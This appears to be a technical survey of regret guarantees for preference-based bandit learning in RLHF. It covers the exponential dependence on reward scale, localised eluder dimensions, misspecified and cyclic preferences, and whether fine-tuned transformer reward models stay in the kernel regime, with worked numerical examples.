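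The probability and the loss in this result are small, so it shows that an exponential wait is possible but not that it is typical. Drawing both responses from the current policy does not solve the problem either. In another example by Li and Yan, an optimistic learner favours two poor responses because its estimates of how they compare with a third are uncertain. But it keeps comparing the two with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. Their own algorithm compares a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. Its regret bound is polynomial in r_max for a single prompt and a finite number of responses.

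### Weighting comparisons by their slope

A learner with small two-arm regret mostly makes close comparisons, where the slope of the sigmoid is near 1/4, so replacing every slope by 1/κ is far too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues trace the use of local slopes to Logistic-UCB-2, a 2020 algorithm for ordinary bandits with yes-or-no feedback. Its regret is of order d√T + κd², so κ no longer multiplies √T.

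In ordinary bandits, the leading term of the best bounds depends on the slope at the best option, as in the second algorithm of Bae and Lee. In a dueling bandit, the learner would ideally compare the best response with itself. This is a tie, so the slope there is always 1/4.

Di and colleagues apply the idea to linear dueling bandits in their algorithm RCDB-S. For each pair it plays, the algorithm adds the error bar to the size of the fitted gap, which gives an upper limit on the size of the true gap. The slope at this limit is a safe lower bound on the true slope, and the algorithm uses it as the weight of that comparison in its matrix. With a fitted gap of 0.5 and an error bar of 1, the weight is 0.149, compared with 1/κ = 0.0025 for B = 3. Without adversarial answers, the regret is of order

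d·B^1.5·√T + d²B²(κ² + Bκ), up to logarithms.

The second part covers the early rounds, when the error bars are wide and the learner may still compare very unequal responses.

### The eluder dimension can be exponential too

A general reward class has no feature matrix in which to weight the comparisons, so the slopes have to enter through the complexity measure. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that the standard eluder dimension is unsuitable for this. They work with a version based on excess losses. A query is ε-independent of earlier ones if some candidate has a total expected excess loss of at most ε on the earlier queries but more than ε on the new one. For logistic models with d features and weight vectors of length up to S ≥ 4, they prove that this dimension can be at least

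((d − 1)/(4b)) · e^(b/4300), where b is the smaller of ⌊S⌋ and d − 1.

For comparisons, S corresponds to 2B. Because of the constant 4,300, this expression exceeds d − 1 only when S is above about 53,000. The more general theorem behind it gives a stronger bound when S is large. If d − 1 is at least S, the exponent in that theorem approaches S/40, and the bound exceeds d − 1 once S is above about 290.

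A direct construction shows how the growth arises at smaller scales. It uses 100 features, B = 20, and pairs whose true gap is −28, so the first response almost always loses. The feature differences of these pairs share one coordinate and point in directions at least 60 degrees apart in the other 99. For each pair, some weight vector of length 20 predicts a gap of 0 on that pair and −10 or less on all the others. Its excess loss is 0.69 on its own pair but at most 0.000045 on each of the others, because gaps of −10 and −28 both mean a nearly certain defeat. A learner can therefore make about 15,000 comparisons on other pairs before their total excess loss reaches 0.69, so the eluder dimension is at least 15,000. With B = 5, the same construction gives only about ten, so it does not show a problem at moderate scales.

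The localised eluder dimension counts only sequences whose threshold lies between ε and an upper limit η. Setting η = 1/(4κ), which is about 0.0006 for B = 3, excludes the construction because it needs a much higher threshold. A candidate whose excess loss on a query is at most 1/(4κ) has a gap error of at most 0.71 on that query, so the slope of the sigmoid changes by at most a factor of about two over that range. The excess loss is then roughly a fixed multiple of the squared gap error, and the class behaves like a linear one with rescaled features. For η up to 1/(4κ), Bakhtiari and colleagues obtain a localised dimension of order d·log(1 + B²/ε), which does not depend on κ.

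Their proof moves a candidate towards the true function until its excess loss on the new query equals the threshold, so the function class must contain every function on the line segment between any two of its members. Linear classes have this property, but the average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size.

In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) object that the regret before localisation in the 2025 version of the work by Bakhtiari and colleagues can be linear in T, which would make the method useless. In the corrected version, Bakhtiari and colleagues change a definition and thank Abeille for pointing out a serious error. The extra term in the corrected version's theorem for logistic models grows exponentially with S but only logarithmically with T.

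### SI-CDB

Zhang and colleagues use the localised dimension for comparisons in an algorithm called SI-CDB. In each round, the algorithm

- fits a reward function r₁ by maximum likelihood and picks its favourite response a;
- forms a confidence set of all reward functions whose total log loss is within β of that of r₁;
- picks a challenger b and a reward function r₂ from the confidence set together, so that 2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a) is as large as possible;
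- compares a with b.

Apart from a term that is the same for all challengers, this score is the fitted reward of b plus a bonus. The bonus is twice the amount by which r₂ gives b a larger lead over a than r₁ does. Suppose that the confidence set contains these three functions:

| Reward function | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, r⋆ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Fitted, r₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
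| Rival | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The greedy choice is response 2. As a challenger, response 1 scores at most 0.3 (with r⋆), response 3 scores 0.5 (with the rival), and response 2 scores −0.7. SI-CDB therefore compares responses 2 and 3, and the two-arm regret is 1.3.

To bound the regret, let L⋆, L₁ and L₂ be the challenger's lead over a under r⋆, r₁ and r₂. The two-arm regret is 2(r⋆(a⋆) − r⋆(a)) − L⋆. The learner could also have chosen a⋆ together with r⋆, so the score of that choice is no higher than the score of b with r₂. Since a is the favourite of r₁, we also have r₁(a⋆) ≤ r₁(a). Combining the two gives

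Regret in the round ≤ 2L₂ − L₁ − L⋆ = 2(L₂ − L⋆) + (L⋆ − L₁).

The regret is therefore at most twice the gap error of r₂ plus the gap error of r₁, both on the pair the learner compared. In the example, this bound is 2 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7.

Zhang and colleagues chose the coefficients 2, −1 and −2 to make this argument work, but a simpler rule would be enough. If the challenger is chosen only to maximise its lead L₂, the regret is at most 2L₂ − L⋆, which is no larger than the bound above because L₁ is never positive. In the example, this rule selects response 1, and the regret is 0.4.

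### Rounds with small and large errors

The next step splits the rounds according to the larger of the two gap errors. In rounds where this error is at most some u, the regret is at most 3u. The true gap never exceeds the two-arm regret, so it is also at most 3u, and both estimated gaps are at most 4u. All the relevant slopes are therefore at least σ′(4u), a bound that does not depend on B. This step needs both responses to be good, because comparing the best response with a very poor one would make the gap large and the outcome nearly certain.

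In the remaining rounds, the slope may be as small as 1/κ, so the proof bounds only how many there are. An error above u means an excess loss above u²/(2κ). But r₁ and r₂ both fit the past comparisons well, with a total excess loss of at most 4β. As in the standard eluder argument, this can happen only a limited number of times, and each such round costs at most 4B. Altogether,

Regret ≤ 3√(2TΓ/σ′(4u)) + 8B(8κβ/u² + 1)·D_u + 8B.

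Here Γ is of order β·log(BT) times the localised eluder dimension for thresholds from 1/T to u²/8, and D_u is the localised dimension at the single threshold u²/(2κ). (The published theorem has 4B in place of the first 8B, omitting a factor of two that appears in its proof.) The bound holds for every u, and the learner does not need to know which rounds have small errors.

With u = 1/4, the factor 1/σ′(4u) is only 5.1. For linear rewards, however, the bound on the localised dimension applies only to thresholds up to 1/(4κ), so u has to shrink as κ grows. Zhang and colleagues set u = 1/√κ, which turns κ/u² into κ². Since β is of order Bd for linear rewards, up to logarithms, the result is

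d√(BT) + d²B²κ².

The first term matches the lower bound of order d√T in its dependence on d and T, and reduces the B^1.5 factor in RCDB-S's bound to √B. The second term is as large as the corresponding term for RCDB-S.

### How long the second term dominates

With d = 10 and B = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is about 1.5 × 10⁸, and the first is smaller until T reaches about 7 × 10¹³. Their sum falls below the trivial bound of 4BT after about 12 million comparisons. The older bound, κd√T, falls below 4BT after about 110,000 comparisons and stays smaller than the sum until T reaches about 1.3 billion. The older bound is therefore better for any realistic number of human judgments at this scale, even though its leading term contains the exponential factor.

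The constants make the second term even larger. At T = 1,000,000 and 95% confidence, the formula for β gives about 42,000. Even if D_u were only 10, the second term would be about 10¹³.

The proof can avoid one factor of κ by dividing the rounds by excess loss, as Bakhtiari and colleagues do, instead of by gap error. If r₁ and r₂ both have an excess loss of at most 1/(4κ) on the pair played, their gap errors are at most 0.71, the gaps are at most 2.9, and the slope is at least 0.05 for any B. In every other round, at least one excess loss exceeds 1/(4κ), and the counting argument limits the number of such rounds to order κβD instead of κ²βD. The second term therefore becomes d²B²κ. The table compares the two versions for d = 10, again without constants and logarithms.

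| B | d²B²κ² | Comparisons until d√(BT) is larger | d²B²κ | Comparisons until d√(BT) is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,100 | 820,000 | 950 | 9,100 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹³ | 365,000 | 4.4 × 10⁸ |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹² | 3 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10¹² |

For B = 3, the improved bound is smaller than κd√T after about 8,000 comparisons, before either bound is informative. But its second term still grows exponentially with B, and for B = 5 that term dominates for trillions of comparisons.

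### What localisation does for neural rewards

SI-CDB works for any reward class that contains the true reward, but Zhang and colleagues evaluate the localised dimension only for linear rewards. Localisation may not help much for networks. The lower bound for a ReLU unit with a bias uses a true reward of zero and candidate rewards that each have one narrow bump. A bump of height h has an excess loss of about h²/8 when the learner compares its peak with a response of reward zero, and none elsewhere. The regret proof allows thresholds down to 1/T, which a bump of height 0.003 exceeds when T = 1,000,000. With ten inputs, the sphere has room for more than ten billion such bumps. Localisation therefore removes the exponential dependence on the reward scale but not on the number of inputs.

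The theorem requires an exact maximum-likelihood fit and, in every round, an exact joint search over challengers and the confidence set. Zhang and colleagues suggest gradient-based approximations for practical use, but the guarantee does not cover them.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose an alternative algorithm, GINOP, for a fixed set of options without changing contexts. It selects both options at once, using a score that adds their fitted rewards to the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the difference between their rewards. This is the joint score of Di and colleagues, with functions in place of weight vectors. The regret bound uses another modified measure, the locally sensitive eluder dimension, and κ appears only in a lower-order term. The paper evaluates this dimension only for linear and kernelised rewards, so it also does not establish how large the dimension is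 for a network whose features change during training.

### Measuring progress in win probability

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) avoids the exponential factor in a different way. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, trains one policy, the learner, by comparing its responses with those of a second policy, the sampler. Rewards have a range of R_max, which corresponds to 2B. The analysis first bounds the regret in win probability, which is the gap between how often the best responses would beat the sampler's and how often the learner's do. Because this regret is measured in win probability, bounding it does not require dividing by the slope of the sigmoid.

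A loss in win probability can be converted back to a loss in reward only if the sampler is good enough. If the reward of the learner's response is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's, the learner's loss in reward relative to the best response is at most 20R_max times its loss in win probability. But suppose the sampler is poor, so that the best response's reward is 10 higher than the sampler's and the learner's is 8 higher. The learner then loses 2 units of reward, but its win probability is only 0.03 percentage points lower.

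SE-POPO therefore improves the sampler in stages, starting from the reference policy. Even with a poor sampler, the first stage finds a policy that usually beats it, and a response that wins 75% of the time is better by 1.1 units of reward. This policy becomes the sampler for the next stage. After about R_max stages, the sampler is close enough to the best responses for the conversion to work. To get within ε of the best policy's reward, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

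d·R_max⁷·log N/ε².

A polynomial of degree seven can still be large. For B = 3, R_max⁷ is about 280,000, while κ², the factor that a bound of order κ√T implies, is about 164,000. The polynomial becomes smaller than κ² once B exceeds about 3.3. For B = 5, R_max⁷ is 10 million and κ² is about 490 million.

The theorem also assumes that every candidate's win probability is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. Rewards that are linear in a few features do not satisfy this assumption with the same d, because the sigmoid makes the win probabilities nonlinear in those features. An extension in the appendix replaces d with a general complexity measure. The resulting bound is polynomial in the reward scale only if that measure does not grow exponentially with the scale, as the eluder dimension can.

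The guarantee covers only the final policy, not the reward lost by the sampler's responses during training. If prompts come from a fixed distribution, a learner could stop training at a suitable point and use the final policy for both responses from then on. Its two-arm regret would then be of order T^(2/3), for a fixed reward scale and complexity.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a reward model provided the preferences. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier optimistic method, and 72.4% for a method without an exploration bonus. The implementation left out part of the theoretical bonus to save computation. The experiments did not vary the reward scale, so they do not test the polynomial dependence on it.

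A separate experiment shows the effect of saturation more directly. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained one model on pairs of its own responses and another on pairs in which the second response came from the initial model. Their win rates against the initial model were similar, 91.2% and 89.4%. But the average reward was −0.02 for the first and −2.63 for the second. (The published table has these two averages the other way round, which contradicts the text and the main results.)

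### The exponential factor under a KL penalty

The logarithmic regret bound of Wu and colleagues for greedy sampling under a KL penalty has a different exponential factor, e^η, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) improves this bound by removing the eluder dimension entirely. For comparisons under the BTL model, the new regret bound is of order

η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

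This is a substantial gain for neural rewards, whose eluder dimension can be enormous. But the bound still has an exponential factor of η·e^(2η), which is larger than the e^η that Wu and colleagues state. According to the newer paper, their proof also gives η·e^(2η) once one keeps track of every factor of η. For η = 10, η·e^(2η) is about 4.9 billion, while e^η is about 22,000.

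## Checking realizability: is the true reward in the class?

Most of the regret bounds so far assume realizability. For comparisons, this assumption combines three claims:

- a single scalar reward explains all the preferences;
- the sigmoid turns reward gaps into win probabilities;
- the reward class contains that reward function.

If any of these is false, the learner can keep losing a fixed amount per round, however many comparisons it makes.

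### How each claim can fail

A single reward cannot produce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A group of people can have such preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

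Under the BTL model, the log-odds of a win equal the reward gap, so they must sum to zero around any cycle. Here they sum to 3 × 0.69 = 2.08, so every BTL fit gets at least one gap wrong by 0.69 or more. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines BTL scores for such cases as the least-squares fit to the observed log-odds, which here gives all three responses the same score.

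Whether the sigmoid is the right curve depends on how randomness enters the judgments. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the BTL model from a more general one in which each response has a random score, but only for particular score distributions. Normally distributed scores give a slightly different curve. If A beats B and B beats C, each 90% of the time, the BTL model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, while normal scores with equal variances predict 99.5%. The total excess log loss of the wrong prediction reaches 5 after about 1,900 comparisons of A with C.

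Careless answers cause larger errors. Suppose annotators answer at random 10% of the time, and the reward falls by 3 from A to B and by 3 again from B to C. A then beats B 90.7% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. From these two rates, the BTL model predicts that A beats C 99.0% of the time, but the actual rate is 94.8%.

The judge's preference can also depend on which option it sees first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that a language model's probabilities for the two orders of the same pair may not sum to 1, and makes them symmetric before fitting a BTL model. If a dueling bandit always shows its greedy choice first and the judge favours the first position, the fitted model will overestimate that choice's advantage. Randomising the order prevents this.

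Even if the BTL model holds exactly, the reward class may be too small to contain the true reward. For example, frozen features may not encode whether a cited source exists, although annotators check this.

### Finding the failure in held-out comparisons

If the data contain several comparisons of each pair, a reader can fit the following models to part of the data and compare their log losses on the rest.

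| Model | What it assumes | Likely problem if its loss exceeds that of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| A separate win rate for each pair | Nothing about rewards | |
| One free score per response, any increasing curve | A single scalar reward | Cycles or conflicting criteria |
| One free score per response, sigmoid | The BTL model | Wrong curve or careless answers |
| The trained reward model | The BTL model and the reward class | The class is too small, or training has not found its best member |

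*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) compares BTL scores with separate win rates in this way and also measures cyclic residuals. After the authors discarded part of the data, there were fewer signs of misspecification, and the BTL scores predicted held-out comparisons no worse than win rates did.

This is only weak support for the BTL model. The result applies only to the comparisons the authors kept, and separate win rates are a noisy baseline. With 20 comparisons per pair, estimating each win rate separately adds about 0.025 to the log loss. Near a tie, a BTL fit whose reward gap is wrong by 0.45, or about 11 percentage points in win probability, adds a similar amount, so the error could go unnoticed.

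### What breaks in the proof

Optimism works because the confidence set contains the true reward. Ben Yahmed and colleagues, for example, rely on a lemma that the true reward stays in the set in every round. The lemma's only stated condition is that rewards are bounded, but it also depends on the paper's separate realizability assumption.

If the true reward function is not in the class, the best substitute is the nearest candidate, at distance ε. This candidate's total excess loss can grow linearly with the number of comparisons, while the radius of the confidence set grows only logarithmically. The set can therefore eventually exclude the nearest candidate.

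Suppose there are two kinds of prompt, each with a detailed and a short response. The detailed response is better by 0.2 on coding prompts and worse by 0.2 on trivia prompts. The only feature is the amount of detail, so every candidate must predict the same gap w for both kinds. The nearest candidate has w = 0, and its rewards are wrong by ε = 0.1.

If coding prompts come first, the fitted gap approaches 0.2. If the confidence set allows a total excess log loss of 5, it excludes w = 0 after about 1,000 comparisons, and every remaining candidate gives the detailed response a higher reward. When trivia prompts arrive, the learner compares the detailed response with itself and incurs a two-arm regret of 0.4 per round. These comparisons provide no information, so the learner never corrects the error.

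*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives an example with numerical rewards in which a small ε causes a much larger loss for LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards. In the first half of the run, all options have feature vectors of length ε, so an error of ε in the reward can reverse the sign of a weight. The true weights are (1/2, −1/2), but the fitted weights approach (−1/2, 1/2).

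In the second half, the learner chooses between an option with features (2, 1), whose true reward is 1/2, and one with reward 0. The fit predicts −1/2 for the better option, so in a long enough run the learner never tries it and loses 1/2 per round. With ε = 0.05, about 2.4 million rounds are enough. The paper gives a prediction of −1 and a loss of 1 per round, but its own numbers lead to −1/2 and 1/2.

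If ε is known, the learner can avoid this failure by adding a second bonus to each option's score. The bonus is the largest effect that past errors of size ε could have had on the prediction. Lattimore and colleagues show that the regret is then of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors.

### The price of an error in a linear class

With ε = 0.05 and d = 100, the term ε√d is 0.5 per round and does not shrink as T grows. Over a million rounds it adds up to 500,000, compared with 100,000 for the learning term d√T. The two terms are equal at T = 40,000, and after that the error in the class dominates the bound.

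The factor √d arises because a linear fit can add up errors from many options. The predicted reward of a new option is a weighted sum of observed rewards, each of which may deviate from the linear model by up to ε. Lattimore and colleagues show that if the learner observes well-chosen options, the absolute values of these weights sum to at most √(2d), so the deviations change the prediction by at most ε√(2d). For d = 100, observing about 630 options is enough to guarantee this bound.

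The lower bound relies on the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly orthogonal unit vectors. Each vector is an option, and one special option has reward δ while all others have reward 0. A weight vector of length δ in the direction of the special option predicts δ for it and almost 0 for the rest, so the reward is nearly linear. But the other options' rewards don't reveal where the special one is, so the learner has to find it by trial and error.

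The lower bound is ε√((d − 1)/(8 log K)) per round, until the learner has tried about half of the K options. For d = 100 and K = 10,000 this is 0.058, slightly more than ε. For d = 4,096 and the same K it is 0.37, while ε√d is 3.2. With 16 fixed options, the bound applies for fewer than eight rounds. The 0.5 per round is therefore the loss that the guarantee permits, and a learner with few options may do much better.

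A bandit can incur a large loss even when the error on random held-out comparisons is low. If the test options come from the same distribution as the training options, the average squared error of a linear fit to n observed rewards is of order d/n + ε², so the ε² term does not grow with d. But a bandit selects the options that look best, whose rewards it often overestimates.

### Prices for regression oracles and comparisons

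With a regression oracle, the price depends on the number of options instead of the number of features. For ordinary bandits with losses between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin prove a regret bound of

2√(KT·Reg) + 5ε√K·T.

With K = 16 and ε = 0.05, ε√K is 0.2 per round. Multiplying by the explicit constant of 5 gives 1, which is no better than the trivial bound.

The argument also works for MinMaxDB, the regression-oracle method for comparisons. An error of ε in each reward changes the gap between two responses by at most 2ε and their margin by at most ε. The bound on the oracle's total squared error then rises from Reg to Reg + ε²T. If the learner knows ε and sets its exploration accordingly, its best-response regret is at most

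√(KT·Reg) + ε√K·T.

For 16 responses and ε = 0.05, the last term is again 0.2 per round in margin units. For B = 1, this corresponds to a two-arm regret of at most about 1.1 per round, where the maximum possible is 4.

The linear dueling proof gives a worse result. To allow for the error, the radius of its ellipsoid must grow by κε√t/2, which adds κε√d to the regret per round, up to logarithms. With d = 100 and B = 1, this is about 4.8, which exceeds the trivial bound of 4. A proof that uses local slopes might reduce the factor κ.

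All these methods require ε as an input. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for numerical losses by combining several copies of an algorithm. For linear classes, the combined algorithm has regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors.

Foster and colleagues also define ε as an average over rounds, not a maximum over all inputs. If 1% of prompts have an error of 0.5 and the rest have none, the maximum is 0.5 but the root-mean-square average is 0.05. They point out that the learner does not appear able to estimate either quantity without knowing the true mean losses. Their theorem guarantees that the learner adapts to ε, but it does not establish how large ε is.

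*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) mentions agnostic algorithms, which do not assume realizability. Their regret is relative only to the best policy in a given class, so it can be small even if every policy in that class often picks poor responses.

### How often model judges are inconsistent

Several recent papers count cycles in the judgments of language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tests three models on sets of three answers to the same long-form question. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, two public preference datasets, and varies the order of the responses to reduce position bias.

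| Source | Judge | Share of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |

These rates do not refute the BTL model, because a judge who follows it exactly also produces cycles by chance. If each of the three comparisons were a fair coin flip, a cycle would occur 25% of the time. For responses with rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, comparing each pair once under BTL produces a cycle 21.5% of the time, which is higher than the rate for any judge in the table. But if a judge always gives the same answer to the same pair, even one cycle is inconsistent with a single reward function.

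Comparing the same three responses repeatedly is a better test. Under the BTL model, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, at 10.8% each in this example. With the three groups of annotators whose rankings conflict, one direction has probability 29.6% and the other 3.7% if a random annotator answers each comparison.

For a regret bound, the size of the violations matters more than their number. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) criticises simple counts for ignoring size and proposes a measure of the size of the deviation instead. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B and B to C. A count records one violation whether the judge then prefers A to C 49% of the time or never, although the first case is much closer to a consistent ranking.

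Better prompts may not make an LLM judge's preferences transitive. *ELSPR* (2025) cites findings that even GPT-4 has substantially non-transitive preferences as a judge, and that trying six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

Some inconsistency may come from a mixture of consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) repeatedly asks a language model to choose between items from a fixed set. Combining several consistent rankings can produce a cycle, and the paper's mixture model recovers the rankings from the combined answers.

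*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies formal tests to Llama models' choices between gambles. It reports a violation of a transitivity model in 7 of 11 instances for Llama 3 8B. Across the Llama models, a mixture of transitive preferences best described the choices in most cases.

If the cause is a mixture of user types and the context identifies each user's type, each type can have its own reward and the BTL model may hold again. Without that information, the learner has to work with the combined win probabilities, which may contain cycles.

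These figures are all for model judges, so they apply directly only when a model provides the comparisons. Lee and colleagues cite psychological studies from as early as 1954 as evidence of cycles in human preferences, but a bound for human feedback needs measurements on the annotators who provide it.

### Models that allow cycles

One way to handle cyclic preferences is to give up the scalar reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a general preference model that assigns a score s(a, b) to each pair, with s(a, b) = −s(b, a). These scores do not have to come from a ranking.

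The generalised bilinear model of Lee and colleagues sets the win probability to σ(φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b)), where φ is a known feature map and Θ is a matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Two features are enough to produce a preference cycle. If three responses have unit feature vectors 120 degrees apart and the off-diagonal entries of Θ are 0.8 and −0.8, each response beats the next in the cycle with probability 2/3. Linear BTL rewards are a special case that requires one extra constant feature and a Θ of rank 2.

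This flexibility makes the class harder to explore. Its eluder dimension is of order d² even for low rank. A low-rank matrix can have a single large entry and its mirror image, so a sequence of queries can test the d(d − 1)/2 possible positions one at a time. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on this dimension, which is about 14,500 when the link between scores and probabilities is linear, d = 100, the norm bound is 1 and the scale is 0.01.

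The goal also has to change, because a cycle may leave no response that beats all others. Lee and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium, a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They add a penalty, such as the KL divergence, to this objective. Their regret bound for greedy sampling is at most of order

d²·√(T/C), up to logarithms and curvature factors,

where C measures how well an exploration policy covers the features and is at most 1/d. For d = 100, the bound is at least 100,000·√T. Without the penalty, the loss per round is at most 1/2, so the bound becomes informative only after about 4 × 10¹⁰ comparisons.

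General preference models still require realizability. Wu and colleagues, who also cover preferences without a scalar reward, assume that the true preference function belongs to the class. This is weaker than assuming BTL, but a class of preference functions can also be too small to contain the true one.

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, make no assumption about the preferences, which an adversary may change over time. They compare the learner with the Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of beating the others. For K options and T rounds, they prove regret of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms, and a matching lower bound. But the options are fixed, so the learner cannot use what it learns from one prompt to answer another.

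Bakhtiari and colleagues relax a different part of the assumption. For ordinary bandits with logistic models, they require only that the class contains the true mean outcome, and the outcomes can have any distribution between 0 and 1. This helps if a judge returns graded scores or if each observation averages several annotators' answers. It doesn't help when each observation is a single win or loss, because the win probability determines the whole distribution and must still belong to the class.

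### Making the class larger

A large network can approximate almost any reward, so enlarging the class can make the approximation error ε small. It also makes the class more complex, which can raise the regret bound by more than the smaller error lowers it.

For an optimistic learner, the complexity of the class also multiplies the error ε. To keep the nearest candidate in the confidence set, β² must grow in proportion to ε²T. In the eluder counting argument, the widths then level off at order ε√D, where D is the eluder dimension, instead of shrinking to zero. Up to logarithms, this is ε√d for linear rewards and εd for the bilinear model. With d = 100, switching from the linear class to the bilinear model therefore reduces this part of the bound only if it reduces ε more than tenfold. For a single ReLU unit with ten inputs, D can be about 9.8 million, and ε would have to be below about 0.0003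 to keep ε√D below 1.

With a regression oracle, the ε√K penalty does not depend on the class, but Reg does. Foster and Rakhlin measure the complexity of the class by the logarithm of its covering number. If this logarithm grows like ρ^(−p) as the distance ρ shrinks, the best possible regret for ordinary bandits with independent contexts is of order T^((1+p)/(2+p)), ignoring the dependence on K. Networks with suitable bounds on the norms of their weights have p = 2, which gives T^(3/4).

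Suppose a small class has ε = 0.05 and a norm-bounded network has no error. If we ignore constants and the small class's learning term, the network's regret bound is smaller once T^(3/4) is below 0.05T, which happens after 160,000 rounds. If the larger class instead contains every function of ten inputs between 0 and 1 whose slope is at most 1, then p = 10 and the regret is of order T^(11/12), so the larger class has the smaller bound only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ rounds.

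## Checking a fine-tuned transformer against the conditions

Which regret guarantee applies depends on how developers train the reward model. If they freeze the transformer and fit only a linear head, the linear proof applies. If they update the transformer lightly through small adapters, kernel theory could apply, provided training stays close to a linear approximation. If they retrain all of its weights, only the general bounds apply, and these depend on the complexity of the whole class of networks.

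### A frozen transformer with a linear head

When only the head is trainable, the last hidden state is the known feature vector, and d is its length. For d = 4,096, the leading term d√T falls below T only after d², or about 17 million, comparisons, even ignoring constants, logarithms and κ. The trivial two-arm bound for B = 1 is 4T, and d√T falls below that after about a million comparisons. A learner could project the hidden states onto 256 directions, which lowers d² to about 66,000, but realizability fails if the true reward depends on the discarded directions.

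Frozen features may be adequate for ranking responses. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a linear reward model with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences. The linear model ranked 66% of the test pairs correctly and GPT-2 62%. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so a larger fine-tuned transformer might do better. Accuracy also depends only on which response has the higher reward, whereas realizability concerns the size of the gap between the two rewards. A model that doubled every gap would be equally accurate, but it would predict an 88% win rate where the true rate is 73%.

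### Light fine-tuning: does training stay in the kernel regime?

Light fine-tuning often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. Because the updates are small, the network might act as a linear model whose features are its gradients at the pretrained weights.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. A prompt turned each task into filling in a missing word. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, but the thresholds were lenient. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2, so entries could change by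 more than their original size.

A theorem by Malladi and colleagues predicts kernel behaviour in very wide networks if the pretrained model already nearly solves the task. More precisely, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output must approach zero on every example as the width grows. They note that a randomly initialised head violates this condition, and reward models often start with such a head.

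Training the head first on frozen features would help, but noisy preferences also violate the condition. For a comparison with outcome o (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), the derivative of the log loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − o. If one response wins 73% of the time, this derivative is −0.27 after a win and 0.73 after a loss, even when the model predicts the gap exactly. The theorem therefore cannot cover noisy comparisons, however good the pretrained model is.

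*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the attention network it analyses is close, after fine-tuning, to its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. The proof relies on gradients changing smoothly near those weights.

Several groups have since measured the error of the linear approximation on larger models. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and GPT-J models with up to 34 billion parameters on ten language tasks (*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, 2025). On the Llama-3 models, LoRA changed the weights by only 0.12% to 0.16% of the pretrained model's norm. The approximation was within 1% of the output for LoRA, and within 3% when the base model was quantised. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026)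 reports average errors between 0.4% and 2.4% in four settings, with the largest on modular arithmetic.

A network can stay close to its linear approximation even when fine-tuning updates all its weights. In *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024), full fine-tuning moved the weights by about 0.25%, and the linear approximation had a relative squared error between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, or typical errors of 0.3% to 3%. However, the starting model had already been trained on all the tasks, and the experiment fine-tuned it on subsets of them.

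Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the linear approximation's error is small relative to the whole output, but such an error can still be large relative to what the model has learned. For example, if fine-tuning raises a reward from 5.0 to 5.2 and the linear approximation predicts 5.15, the error is about 1% of the output but 25% of the change.

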